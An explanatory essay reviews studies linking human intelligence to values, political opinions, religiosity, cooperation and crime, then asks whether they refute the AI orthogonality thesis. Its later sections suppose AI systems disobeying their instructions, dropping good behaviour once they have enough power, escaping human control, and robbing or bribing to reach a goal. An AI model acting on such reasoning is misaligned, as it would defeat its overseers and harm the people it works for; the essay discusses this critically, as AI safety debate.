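The second is language, because people in the smaller study who had learned English as a second language scored lower on the tests and put more weight on conservation values. This could create a link between verbal ability and values even among equally intelligent people. But accounting for language background only changes the correlation from −0.28 to about −0.26.

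### Answering while applying for a job

Job applicants have a reason to describe themselves as employers would like them to be. Anglim, Molloy and colleagues (2022), in *Values assessment for personnel selection*, compared 7,884 job applicants with 1,806 similar people who weren't applying for a job. The applicants said they valued conformity and universalism considerably more, and power and self-direction considerably less. They also rated security, tradition and benevolence higher.

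Anglim and Marty found that smarter job applicants reported valuing conformity and security less than other applicants did, and self-direction, benevolence and universalism more. Neither of two possible distortions explains the whole pattern. If smarter applicants were better at working out what an employer wants to hear, they should have reported more conformity and security, and less self-direction. If they felt less need to impress, they should have reported less benevolence and universalism.

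The effect of applying for different jobs is harder to rule out. A person applying to be a researcher may try to sound independent, while someone applying to be a warehouse safety officer may try to sound careful. If smarter people apply more often for jobs like the first, some of the difference in values could come from the jobs they applied for.

### Does a low score for security mean caring less about safety?

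Schwartz says that people usually care more about values they can easily satisfy. Those who have a lot of freedom at work, for example, come to value self-direction more. But he thinks people care more about security and power when they lack them. People who have lived through economic hardship and social upheaval rate security higher than people who live in comfort.

Smarter people may rate security lower because they tend to have more of it already, much as Grace said that more money wouldn't make her happier. Schwartz also suggests that education helps people cope with life, which makes them less concerned about security.

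Anxiety may contribute too. Schwartz (2022) describes security as one of the values that help people deal with anxiety about an uncertain world. Smarter people tend to score slightly lower on *neuroticism*, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. In *Personality-Intelligence Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) combined 571 samples totaling about 403,000 people and found an average correlation of −0.07 between neuroticism and general mental ability. Someone who rarely feels threatened may say that security isn't a priority but still react to real danger as quickly as anyone else.

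### Curiosity, kindness and selfishness

Personality studies also suggest that smarter people are more independent-minded. In *Personality and Intelligence*, Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) combined results from 162,636 people. The trait most closely related to intelligence was openness to experience, which includes curiosity and imagination, with a correlation of 0.20. The correlation for neuroticism was −0.09, close to Stanek and Ones's figure. Both 2022 correlations are corrected for measurement error.

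Smarter people scored higher on openness mainly because they enjoyed intellectual activities more and were less conventional. They also tended to be slightly less sociable and less orderly. Openness, like values, was more closely related to crystallized than to fluid intelligence.

There is less evidence that smarter people are kinder. The 2022 paper describes an earlier meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.00 between intelligence and *agreeableness*, the tendency to be warm and considerate. This makes it less certain that the job applicants' higher ratings for benevolence reflect a kinder character.

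Smarter people also don't seem to be more ruthless. *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found correlations close to zero between intelligence and the *dark triad* traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which is a willingness to manipulate others). The study of 731 Australians found a correlation of −0.02 between intelligence and *honesty–humility*, a trait that tends to be low in people with dark-triad traits.

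### Politics, prejudice and religion

Smarter people tend to be less conservative on social questions such as women's rights and immigration. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) combined 67 studies and found an average correlation of −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes. The correlation was negative in 57 of the studies and positive in nine.

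On economic questions, the link is weaker and in the opposite direction. Jedinger and Burger (2021), in *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, combined results from 46,426 people. The average correlation between ability and conservative economic views, such as opposition to redistributing income, was 0.07. Results varied widely between studies.

Jedinger and Burger looked at American survey data and found that intelligence was linked to economic views in two ways that partly cancel out. Smarter people had higher incomes, and people with higher incomes were more economically conservative. But smarter people also had less need for certainty, and people with less need for certainty were less economically conservative.

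Smarter people's economic views don't fit easily with their greater stated concern for everyone's welfare. Opposing redistribution doesn't prove indifference to the poor, since a person can believe that free markets help the poor most. But the role of income suggests that some smart people are also protecting their own money, and so still care about having it.

Smarter people are also less prejudiced on average. Across 23 studies, Onraet and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between intelligence and prejudice. In the study of 731 Australians, the correlation between intelligence and negative attitudes to diversity at work was −0.24. The participants answered those questions confidentially, six months to three years after applying for a job, so they had less reason to give answers that would please an employer.

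However, the result depends on which groups researchers ask about. According to the Australian paper, Brandt and Crawford (2016) found that people with higher ability were less prejudiced against Black and Hispanic people, but more prejudiced against Christians, conservatives and big business. A survey that asked only about disadvantaged groups would make smarter people look more tolerant in general than they are.

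Smarter people also tend to be less religious. Zuckerman, Silberman and Hall (2013) found this by combining 63 studies in *The Relation Between Intelligence and Religiosity*. Zuckerman, Li and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with 83 studies in *The Negative Intelligence–Religiosity Relation*. The correlation between intelligence and religious belief was between −0.20 and −0.23 among both college students and other adults. The 2013 analysis found a weaker link with religious behaviour than with belief, which may help explain why smarter Americans in Meisenberg's study went to church slightly more often.

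Weaker attachment to religion and tradition could affect how people make moral judgements. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* describes two samples in which people with higher ability put slightly less weight on *moral foundations*, the intuitive concerns people draw on to decide what is right. People with higher verbal ability in particular tended to be less concerned with "purity", which covers bodily sanctity and traditional moral boundaries. People can give these intuitions less weight without caring less about others, but the finding is another reason not to conclude from the results on benevolence that smarter people are more moral.

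### Do values affect behaviour?

Schwartz describes an experiment in Israel that tested whether people act on the values they state. In it, 90 people rated their values and then played a game with an anonymous partner. They could cooperate by taking the equivalent of €1 for themselves and giving their partner €0.80, which left them with €0.20 less than the choice that paid them most.

Valuing benevolence correlated with cooperation at 0.38, and valuing power at −0.37. Among people who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated, compared with 35 to 43% in the other groups. People who valued both were thus much less cooperative than those who valued only benevolence, which supports Schwartz's claim that choices depend on the balance between competing values. The sample was small, so the percentages are approximate.

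Values can guide behaviour in this way without making smarter people behave very differently from others. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and benevolence were 0.1, and benevolence affected cooperation as strongly as it seemed to in this experiment (0.38). The effect of intelligence on cooperation through benevolence would then be tiny (0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038). Researchers therefore have to study directly how smarter people treat others.

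### Violent crime

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the Swedish military tests to criminal records for 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction for violent crime. Between full brothers, the link was still clear but only about half as strong, which suggests that family background explains much of it.

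Criminal convictions are an imperfect guide to how much someone cares about other people. Smarter offenders may be better at avoiding arrest, and smarter people may also have more to lose. Suppose two equally angry men in a pub each want to hit someone who insulted them. One walks away because he would lose his well-paid job if he went to prison. The other is unemployed and throws a punch. This doesn't mean that the first man cares more about the person he wanted to hit.

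### Cooperation and foresight

In another experiment, smarter people had a selfish reason to cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*) tested participants' abstract reasoning and divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. Members of each group then played a *repeated prisoner's dilemma* with one another. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows how many points a player earns.

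| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48 | 12 |
| **You defect** | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, defecting always earns you more points. If the other player cooperates, you get 50 points instead of 48, and if the other player defects, you get 25 instead of 12. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 25 points, when each could have had 48 by cooperating.

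When the game is repeated, even a selfish person can do better by cooperating. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same two players would meet again, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Two people who cooperate throughout can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. If you defect from the first round and your partner responds by defecting for the rest of the match, you can expect 50 + (3 × 25) = 125. You gain 2 points in the first round but lose 69 over the other three.

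The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began by cooperating at similar rates. Cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Because the difference grew with experience, it suggests that smarter people were better at learning what benefited them in the long run. If they were simply kinder, you would expect them to cooperate more from the first round.

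The difference between the groups disappeared when the experimenters used a lower chance of another round. Foresight matters less in that version because cooperating has a smaller advantage. If the chance of another round is 50%, for example, a match lasts two rounds on average. Cooperating throughout then earns 96 points, compared with 75 for defecting first and facing defection afterwards, so the advantage falls from 67 points to 21. Someone who cooperated out of kindness would have no obvious reason to stop just because the match was likely to be shorter.

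Personality tests gave further evidence that kindness was not the main reason smarter people cooperated more. More agreeable people also cooperated more, but that effect soon faded, while the effect of intelligence lasted.

So smarter people can behave better towards others without caring more about them. They might also cooperate less than other people when they can see that cheating would benefit them.

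### Exceptionally able people

Most of these studies include few people at the very top of the intelligence scale, but the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running American project, follows people who did exceptionally well on tests of mathematical reasoning at about 13. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports a survey of 1,650 participants at around age 50, all of whom had scored in the top 1% for their age.

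Many had very successful careers, but both men and women tended to name family as the most important part of a meaningful life. On average, the men cared more about working full-time, making an impact and earning a high income, while the women more often preferred part-time work that left time for their families, communities and close relationships.

The men's interest in high incomes also suggests that very able people generally still care about money. The women's answers fit the evidence that careers and family life compete more for women than for men. A woman who works part-time to spend more time with her children may earn less than her husband, even if they were equally good at mathematics at age 13.

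This group valued family highly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that exceptionally intelligent people lose interest in it. But the survey didn't include people of average ability, who might have valued family even more. "Family" can also mean a spouse or ageing parents, so a person can put it first without ever having wanted children.

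## Does intelligence itself change what people value?

Intelligence probably changes some moral and political opinions. Within families, the sibling with the higher test score tends to be less authoritarian and more socially liberal, which a shared upbringing can't explain. But there is little sign that intelligence changes what people want for its own sake. The best evidence on cause and effect is about politics, so it doesn't show whether intelligence makes people care less about their own safety or health.

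### New values for new problems

Kanazawa's theory is that general intelligence evolved to solve new problems, and he also uses it to explain people's values. He argues that the human brain has trouble understanding things that didn't exist on the African savanna, and that smarter people have less trouble. People can't really value what they don't understand, so smarter people should be more likely to take up values that our ancestors didn't have, but intelligence should make no difference to older values.

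Kanazawa tested this in *Why liberals and atheists are more intelligent* (2010), using two American surveys, Add Health and the General Social Survey. Smarter people were more likely to be liberals and atheists, and smarter men were more likely to value being faithful to one partner. He counts all three as evolutionarily new. He defines liberalism as real concern for people you aren't related to and a willingness to pay for their welfare. He thinks atheism is new because belief in gods comes from an evolved habit of seeing intentions behind natural events. He thinks fidelity is new only for men, because male ancestors could have several wives.

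As Kanazawa had predicted, smarter people were neither more nor less likely to value marriage, family, children and friends, according to Science 2.0's *Atheists And Liberals More Intelligent, Says Atheist, Liberal Psychologist*. But in 2014 he described choosing to stay childless as a new value, and predicted that smarter people would choose it more often. People who decide against having children generally value having them less, so if smarter people make that choice more often, you would expect them to value children less on average, contrary to his 2010 prediction. The hypothesis can fit either result, depending on how Kanazawa words the value.

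Other values are just as hard to classify. Religions with written scriptures and professional priests didn't exist on the savanna either. If paying for strangers' welfare is a new value, smarter people should favour redistributing income, but Jedinger and Burger found that they were slightly more conservative on economic questions. Violence and theft are old, so intelligence should make no difference to them, yet criminals score below average on intelligence tests. Kanazawa replies that police and courts are new, so less intelligent men may not fully understand the consequences of crime. Almost any behaviour today involves something new, which makes the hypothesis very hard to disprove.

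The psychologists Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan had already objected to the underlying theory in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006). An adaptation such as the eye is a mechanism that nearly everyone has, but *g* summarises how people's test scores differ. Evidence that people differ in *g* therefore doesn't show that a mechanism for solving new problems evolved.

The links are also weak, even though Kanazawa reports that childhood intelligence predicts adult liberalism twice as strongly as sex or race does. The meta-analysis by Onraet and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.13 between ability and conservatism, so the two share less than 2% of their variation.

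Results also differ a great deal between studies. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* that chance explains less than a tenth of the variation between studies of intelligence and political opinion. They argue that if intelligence acted directly on people's moral tastes, its effect should be similar in every society. Some of the variation may come from researchers asking different questions, but the rest suggests that culture matters.

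### Thinking about what we want

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that reasoning lets people reject goals that serve their genes at their own expense. The title refers to Richard Dawkins's description of living things as robots that preserve genes. By thinking deliberately, we can recognize that an automatic response, such as a craving for fatty food, now harms us even though it helped our ancestors, and decide not to act on it. We can also ask whether we want to have a desire, as smokers do when they wish they didn't want cigarettes.

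This does not necessarily mean that smarter people pursue evolutionary goals less. Stanovich distinguishes the ability to reason, which IQ tests measure, from the disposition to stop and question your own beliefs and aims. A brilliant engineer may be less likely than a less able colleague to ask whether she wants the promotion she is working for. *Is this why atheists are, on average, more intelligent?* (Rees, 2010) quotes a report that Stanovich and his colleague Richard West found no correlation between intelligence and the ability to avoid some common errors of intuitive thinking.

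If Stanovich is right, a disposition to reflect should predict people's values better than IQ does. The weak correlations between IQ and values are consistent with this, but also with reflection having no effect on values. His argument also doesn't imply that reflective people will turn away from evolutionary goals. For example, a woman who thinks hard about her life may realise that she wants children more than she had assumed.

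Reasoning can also change people's opinions without changing their values. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) studied 35 moral questions from the General Social Survey, such as whether abortion should be legal. In earlier surveys, people had rated how well arguments about harm, fairness and liberty supported each side. Nearly everyone cares about all three, while conservatives also care a good deal about authority, loyalty and purity. Eriksson and colleagues predicted that people with higher verbal ability would lean towards the side that these arguments supported better, because they are better at seeing which opinions the arguments support.

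The results fit the prediction. For example, arguments of this kind counted against removing books about homosexuality from libraries, and people with higher verbal scores were less likely to want them removed. Across the 35 policies, the correlation between the strength of these arguments and the effect of verbal ability on support was 0.85. This figure compares policies, so it doesn't mean that ability strongly predicts a person's opinions. The effect of ability was also larger among liberals, who rely almost entirely on harm, fairness and liberty. There would be no reason to expect that difference if intelligence pushed everyone towards liberal opinions regardless of their values.

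### Growing up secure

Like Schwartz, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought that people care more about security when they lack it. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he also argued that the conditions people grow up in have a lasting influence on their priorities, so people raised in comfort still take money and safety for granted as adults and care more about aims such as self-expression and having a say in decisions.

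Inglehart was explaining differences between generations and countries, but his theory could apply to intelligence too. Smarter children tend to have better-off parents, so more of them grow up feeling secure. If the theory does apply, smarter people should rate security lower, which they do, and the difference should shrink when researchers compare people who had equally secure childhoods.

Prosperity may well have changed values across whole societies. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that rising prosperity after industrialisation may have started the long shift towards liberal moral opinions. But a simple version of the theory, in which people who have enough money turn to the welfare of others, fits less well with a study of lottery winners, which Edwards and colleagues cite as evidence that more money makes people more right-wing. The study isn't a fair test of Inglehart's own theory,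 since someone who wins the lottery at 50 formed their priorities long before.

If smarter people rate security lower only because they had more secure childhoods, intelligence itself hasn't changed their values. Equally intelligent people raised in poverty would then rate security as highly as their neighbours did.

### Schooling and friends

Smarter people spend longer in education, where teachers and friends may influence their opinions. If this explains the link between intelligence and values, education should change people's opinions, and the link should be much weaker among people with the same education.

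Graduates hold more liberal views on average, but most of the difference seems to come from the families they grew up in. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (Simon, 2022) compared British siblings' attitudes to gender roles, the economy and the environment. This comparison reduced the apparent effect of a degree on cultural attitudes by at least 70%. The remaining effect was small and not always in a liberal direction.

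Ahlskog and Oskarsson (2022) found something similar among Swedish twins. In *Quantifying Bias from Measurable and Unmeasurable Confounders Across Three Domains*, they measured how strongly years of education predicted answers to 34 questions about policy. They first adjusted for differences such as income, occupation and parents' education. When they then compared identical twins, they found only a third of the link that remained after those adjustments.

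Laws that raise the school-leaving age offer another test. Pupils born just after the cut-off date have to stay another year, while those born slightly earlier can leave. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so intelligence and family background can't explain a difference between them. In *Education and Voting Conservative* (2016), the political scientist John Marshall used Britain's 1947 reform in this way, and estimated that each extra year of schooling made people 12 percentage points more likely to vote Conservative in later life. He thinks this is mainly because they earned more. But in *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes* (2019), Charlotte Cavaille and Marshall studied reforms in five European countries and found that extra schooling made people less opposed to immigration.

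So schooling can change opinions, though not always in a liberal direction. These reforms affected people who would otherwise have left school as early as possible, so the results may not apply to university students. The results also don't show whether opinions changed because of what pupils learned, whom they met or what they later earned. Extra schooling may also raise intelligence, so some of its effect on opinions could come from better reasoning.

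Friends and allies can also influence opinions outside school. Edwards and colleagues report that support for price controls among Republican activists rose from 37% before President Nixon introduced them to 82% afterwards. Academics may be another example. Carl (2017), in *Cognitive Ability and Socio-political Beliefs and Attitudes*, concludes that high ability explains most of the excess of socially liberal views among American academics, but less than half of the excess of left-wing economic views. Colleagues' influence may explain some of the rest, although academics also tend to be unusually open to experience, a trait associated with left-wing views.

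### Reading the question differently

Smarter people might also seem to have different values only because they answer questionnaires differently. Suppose Vera and Wendy have no firm opinion on ten statements such as "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn," but Wendy is more likely than Vera to agree when she is unsure. If Wendy agrees with seven and Vera with four, Wendy looks more authoritarian. Researchers can reduce this problem by wording half the statements the other way round, so that agreeing with them counts as less authoritarian.

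Smarter people may also be quicker to recognise the answer that others admire, and so give it. The political science blog Good Authority lists this as one possible reason why bright children report more liberal views as adults. If so, the difference should shrink when people answer anonymously or when researchers watch what they do. However, smarter people openly express more dislike of some groups, such as conservatives and big business, so they can't be hiding all their prejudices. They may be open about these because their friends share them.

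Differences in effort on the intelligence test can also distort the results. Edwards and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50 between people's scores and how hard they said they had tried. If conservatives try less hard on the test, their scores will understate their intelligence. The researchers who suggested this found only mixed evidence for it.

### Evidence from families and genes

Researchers can start to test whether intelligence causes differences in opinion by measuring it before people have settled political views. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), by Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale and summarised by Good Authority, compared mental ability at age 10 with attitudes at 30 in more than 7,000 people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. Brighter children grew up to be more socially liberal, less racist and more supportive of working women, even after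 the researchers adjusted for factors such as education and social class.

Because the test came first, university or adult politics can't have affected the scores. But liberal parents might encourage a child's reading and also pass on their views. To account for this, Edwards and colleagues compared siblings from more than 300 families in Minnesota, including many with adopted children. The siblings took an IQ test at about 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32.

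In the whole sample, including parents, people with an IQ one standard deviation higher were 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined scale of political beliefs. Between siblings, the difference was 0.26. Shared upbringing therefore seems to explain only about a quarter of the link, but the sample was small, and the true difference between siblings could be from about 0.05 to 0.47. The link was clearest for authoritarianism, which was 0.35 standard deviations lower in siblings with an IQ one standard deviation higher.

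These results count against Inglehart's theory as the main explanation of the link with political beliefs, because siblings usually grow up in similar comfort or hardship. Education and income alone also can't easily explain the results, since adjusting for both only reduced the sibling difference from 0.26 to 0.23. The smaller figure could more easily be due to chance, however, and an illness or an inspiring teacher may still have influenced only one sibling.

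Researchers can rule out many of those influences by using a polygenic score for intelligence. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genetic variants, so the child's score is random once researchers account for the parents' scores, and schooling or illness can't change it. Edwards and colleagues found that a score one standard deviation higher went with political beliefs about 0.15 standard deviations further left. Because a one-standard-deviation difference in the score produces a much smaller difference in IQ, scaling the result to a full standard deviation of IQ raised the figure to 0.54.

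This figure is probably too high. Even if the true effect were 0.30, a study of this size would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it. Small studies often get a clear result only when chance exaggerates the effect. After Edwards and colleagues adjusted for education and income, no link between the genetic score and political beliefs remained clear, but the adjusted analysis had only a 27% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30.

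The scaling also assumes that these genetic variants affect political beliefs only through intelligence, but some might make people more curious as well. If a third of the effect came through curiosity, the figure of 0.54 should be 0.36. The scores are also imprecise, predicting at most about 11% of the variation in cognitive ability between unrelated people, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*.

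Comparing identical twins avoids the problem of genes with several effects, because the twins have the same genes. Ahlskog and Oskarsson's study found a link between IQ and political opinions after ordinary adjustments, and 84% of it remained when identical twins were compared. The drop could easily have been due to chance. On the questions where the link had been clear before the twin comparison, only 52% remained. That figure may be too low, because twins tend to have similar scores, and test errors can make up much of the small difference between them. The comparison also doesn't rule out influences that identical twins don't share, such as different friends and illnesses.

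All the methods point towards some effect of intelligence on political opinion, which is encouraging because each has a different weakness. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### Changed goals or changed opinions?

Edwards and colleagues point out that political opinions depend on what people believe about the world as well as on what they value. One of their questions was whether marijuana should be legal. Suppose a man opposes legalisation because he thinks it would increase addiction, then changes his mind after reading research that persuades him it wouldn't. He now scores as more socially liberal, but he still wants fewer addicts. Smarter people know more on average, so intelligence could change many opinions in this way without affecting anyone's final goals.

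Intelligence can lead people with the same goal to opposite opinions. *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left* (Petrova, 2026) describes Rafael Ahlskog's study of Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958. On average, twins with a higher polygenic score for cognitive ability were no more or less conservative on economic questions. But a higher score led to more left-wing economic views among people from poorer families and more right-wing ones among people from affluent families. Ahlskog's explanation is that smarter people are better at working out which policies benefit their own class. If he is right, both groups want to protect their family's interests and differ only in how to do it.

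On social questions such as immigration and criminal justice, a higher genetic score went with less conservative views in both groups. Class interest doesn't explain this pattern, so it is more likely to reflect a real change in values. But the pattern also fits the theory that smarter people are better at seeing which policies agree with concerns nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding harm.

Less support for authority seems even closer to a change in what people value, but obedience too can be a means to something else. One mother may want her son to be obedient because she thinks children should respect their elders, and another because she expects him to work for bosses who would sack him for arguing. If the second mother learns that employers now prefer people who speak up, she may stop caring about obedience, though she wants him to have a secure job as much as ever. A questionnaire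 would record the same change if the first mother stopped believing that children should respect their elders.

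## Do the human correlations show that intelligence and goals cannot be separated in AI?

Correlations among humans don't show that intelligence and goals are inseparable in AI. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of the two can exist, and a correlation can't show that a combination is impossible. Human data could be some evidence about which goals intelligent machines are likely to have, but the known links are weak, mostly concern opinions rather than final goals, and may not carry over to machines.

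Myers and Everett suggest in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people often implicitly assume a more intelligent machine would also be more moral.

### What the orthogonality thesis says

Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes, meaning axes at right angles, on a graph where almost every point stands for an agent that could exist. One such agent is a *superintelligence*, a machine far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Another has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

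He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. IQ tests measure some of this skill in people, but a machine's abilities need not be correlated the way people's are. For example, a chess program can plan extremely well at chess and be unable to do anything else.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also limited to what is possible "in principle". Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply we could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal we liked, such as respect for humans.

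Bostrom also separates intelligence from being reasonable in a wider sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that, even if it is, the man could still be excellent at planning, and might be very efficient at booking all his operations for Tuesdays.

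### Possible or likely?

People can read the orthogonality thesis as a *possibility claim*, that a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal can exist, or as a *tendency claim*, that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the minds that actually arise. For example, you could build a car with square wheels, but you would be surprised to see one on the road. A commenter on the blog post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that any pairing of intelligence and goals may be possible in a machine in principle, but that some pairings are much easier for humans to build than others.

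Another post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, criticizes people worried about AI for shifting between three claims. The weakest is that a highly intelligent AI could in theory be hostile to humans. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance it will be. The strongest is that you can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so if the strongest claim were true, an AI would almost certainly be dangerous. Arguing only for the weakest claim gives no reason to believe the other two.

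The post also describes two small polls about what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. An early comment may have influenced the second poll's answers. The polls are too small to show how common each reading is, but they show that people who discuss the thesis disagree about what it means.

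Bostrom himself says that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. If he is right, the AIs people build are more likely to have some goals than others.

No correlation can refute the claim that intelligence and goals can be separated, because a correlation describes what is common, not what is possible. Even if every living person with an IQ above 130 were kind, a brilliant and cruel mind could still be possible. In reality, exceptions are common. If the correlation between intelligence and prejudice is −0.19, about 44% of people in the smarter half of the population are more prejudiced than average.

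The strongest version of the claim is that intelligence and goals are independent in every kind of mind. Humans may be a counterexample, because intelligence probably has some effect on their moral and political opinions. But this isn't certain, since opinions aren't final goals.

### An argument from humans

Someone who wanted to use the human findings against the tendency claim would need an argument like this:

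1. Smarter people hold systematically different values from other people.
2. Their intelligence causes the difference.
3. The effect continues beyond the human range.
4. It also holds for minds with a very different origin and structure.

If all four premises are true, very intelligent machines will tend to have certain values. The argument fails if any premise is false. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). It is hard to be 80% sure that the effect would hold for machines.

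Smarter people hold somewhat different values, but the differences are small and don't all point towards kindness. One informal check used PersonalityMap, a website whose AI model predicts how people's answers to different questions correlate. It found no meaningful positive link between scores on the ACT, an American university entrance test, and agreement with statements about doing good. This is weak evidence because the correlations are predicted, people may misreport their scores, and many who never planned to go to university won't have taken the test. It is also easy to agree with a noble statement. Still, the result fits the studies that found almost no link between intelligence and agreeableness.

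Some of the values associated with intelligence in humans would be undesirable in a powerful machine. Smarter people tend to care more about independence and less about conformity. If machines followed the same trend, smarter ones might be less likely to do as they were told.

The claim that intelligence causes these differences is partly true. Comparisons of siblings and twins suggest that intelligence changes some political opinions, but a person can change an opinion while wanting the same things as before. The argument that intelligence and goals cannot be separated works only if intelligence changes final goals, and there is little evidence that it does.

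### Beyond the human range

A straight line that fits the human data can give absurd results outside the range of that data. Suppose women with an IQ of 100 have two children on average, and each extra 15 points is associated with 0.17 fewer, as in the mostly American studies. Above an IQ of about 276, the line gives a negative number of children. Some trends are not straight even within the human range, such as the one for Swedish men's family size.

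It isn't clear what an IQ of 276 would mean. IQ scores compare people with other people. Fewer than one person in a billion billion billion would score that high, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The scale therefore can't measure a machine that is much more intelligent than any person.

Opponents of this kind of extrapolation sometimes compare minds to rockets. Very large rockets, such as the Saturn V, have tended to explode less often than the small ones that new companies make, but that is no reason to expect a hastily built rocket a hundred times the size of the Saturn V to be safe.

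One reply is that we know why bigger rockets are safer. Their explosions cost more, so engineers test them more carefully. Nobody tests smarter brains more carefully, so the rocket comparison doesn't explain why smarter people commit fewer crimes. If intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines but related in humans, there should be some reason humans are different.

The reason intelligence might lead to better behaviour matters more than the trend itself. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three possible reasons. An agent may find that treating others well serves its own ends, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these is likely to make a highly intelligent AI safe unless its designers deliberately arrange it.

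Much of the human evidence is consistent with smarter people behaving well because it serves their own ends. They cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when it benefited them, and they often have more to lose by going to prison. A trend with this cause could reverse as an agent became more powerful. For example, if shopkeepers who cheat lose their customers to the shop next door, smarter shopkeepers will tend to be more honest because they see this sooner. But if the smartest one bought every shop in the country, his customers would have nowhere else to go, and he would be smart enough to see that he could now cheat them.

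### Minds with a different origin

Human beings are much more alike than they seem. Bostrom gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different. Their brains had nearly the same structure, and their minds would look very similar when compared with the full range of possible minds. A correlation between intelligence and goals among humans therefore covers only a tiny part of that range. It may reflect how humans happen to be built, and it gives no reason to expect the same correlation in an AI built differently.

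Differences between humans and machines could also explain why intelligence affects values in humans but not in machines. Smarter people seem to be better at seeing which policies avoid harm, but a machine could be just as good at this without caring about harm. Bostrom thinks even an intelligent alien would probably be more like us than an AI would, because evolution might have given it motives to do with food, injury or protecting its young.

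Human data would be directly relevant to a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain. The copy might inherit that person's motives, although Bostrom warns that the copying or later changes could corrupt them. Today's language models are an intermediate case because developers train them on human writing, but researchers can test these models directly, which is a better guide than a correlation among people.

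### What would count as evidence?

Much stronger correlations would at least make the human data harder to dismiss. The table is based on a hypothetical positive, linear correlation between intelligence and concern for other people's welfare. It shows how many people with an IQ of 145 would still care less than the average person does.

| Correlation | People with an IQ of 145 who care less than average |
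|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.003% |

Most of the correlations in the human studies are around 0.2 or lower. At a correlation of 0.2, more than a quarter of these very intelligent people would be less caring than average. Even a 4% chance of being less caring than average would be an alarming risk in a machine with great power over everyone else.

Even a strong correlation in humans would not by itself show that intelligence and goals are inseparable in AI. Researchers would also need to show that intelligence changes which things people want for their own sake, and that the effect doesn't fade at the top of the intelligence scale. The explanation would have to depend on intelligence itself, not on things humans share, such as evolved drives or the need for other people's help.

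Experiments on machines could test the tendency claim more directly. Researchers could train many systems to pursue very different goals, then make them all more capable. If their goals became more alike, that would be strong evidence against the claim, whatever the correlations among humans. If each system pursued its original goal with more skill, that would support the claim.

### Can an intelligent machine question its goals?

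The strongest critics of the orthogonality thesis don't rely on correlations. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who fear AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent machine would escape human control refers to a broad intelligence like ours, only greater, while the claim that it could have any goal refers to *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but doubt that it holds for the broader kind.

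Müller and Cannon say that broad intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to have fund, and let the child win. She may also stop playing if something more important comes up. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go, and which is clever enough to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why it would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so a more intelligent agent should be able to as well.

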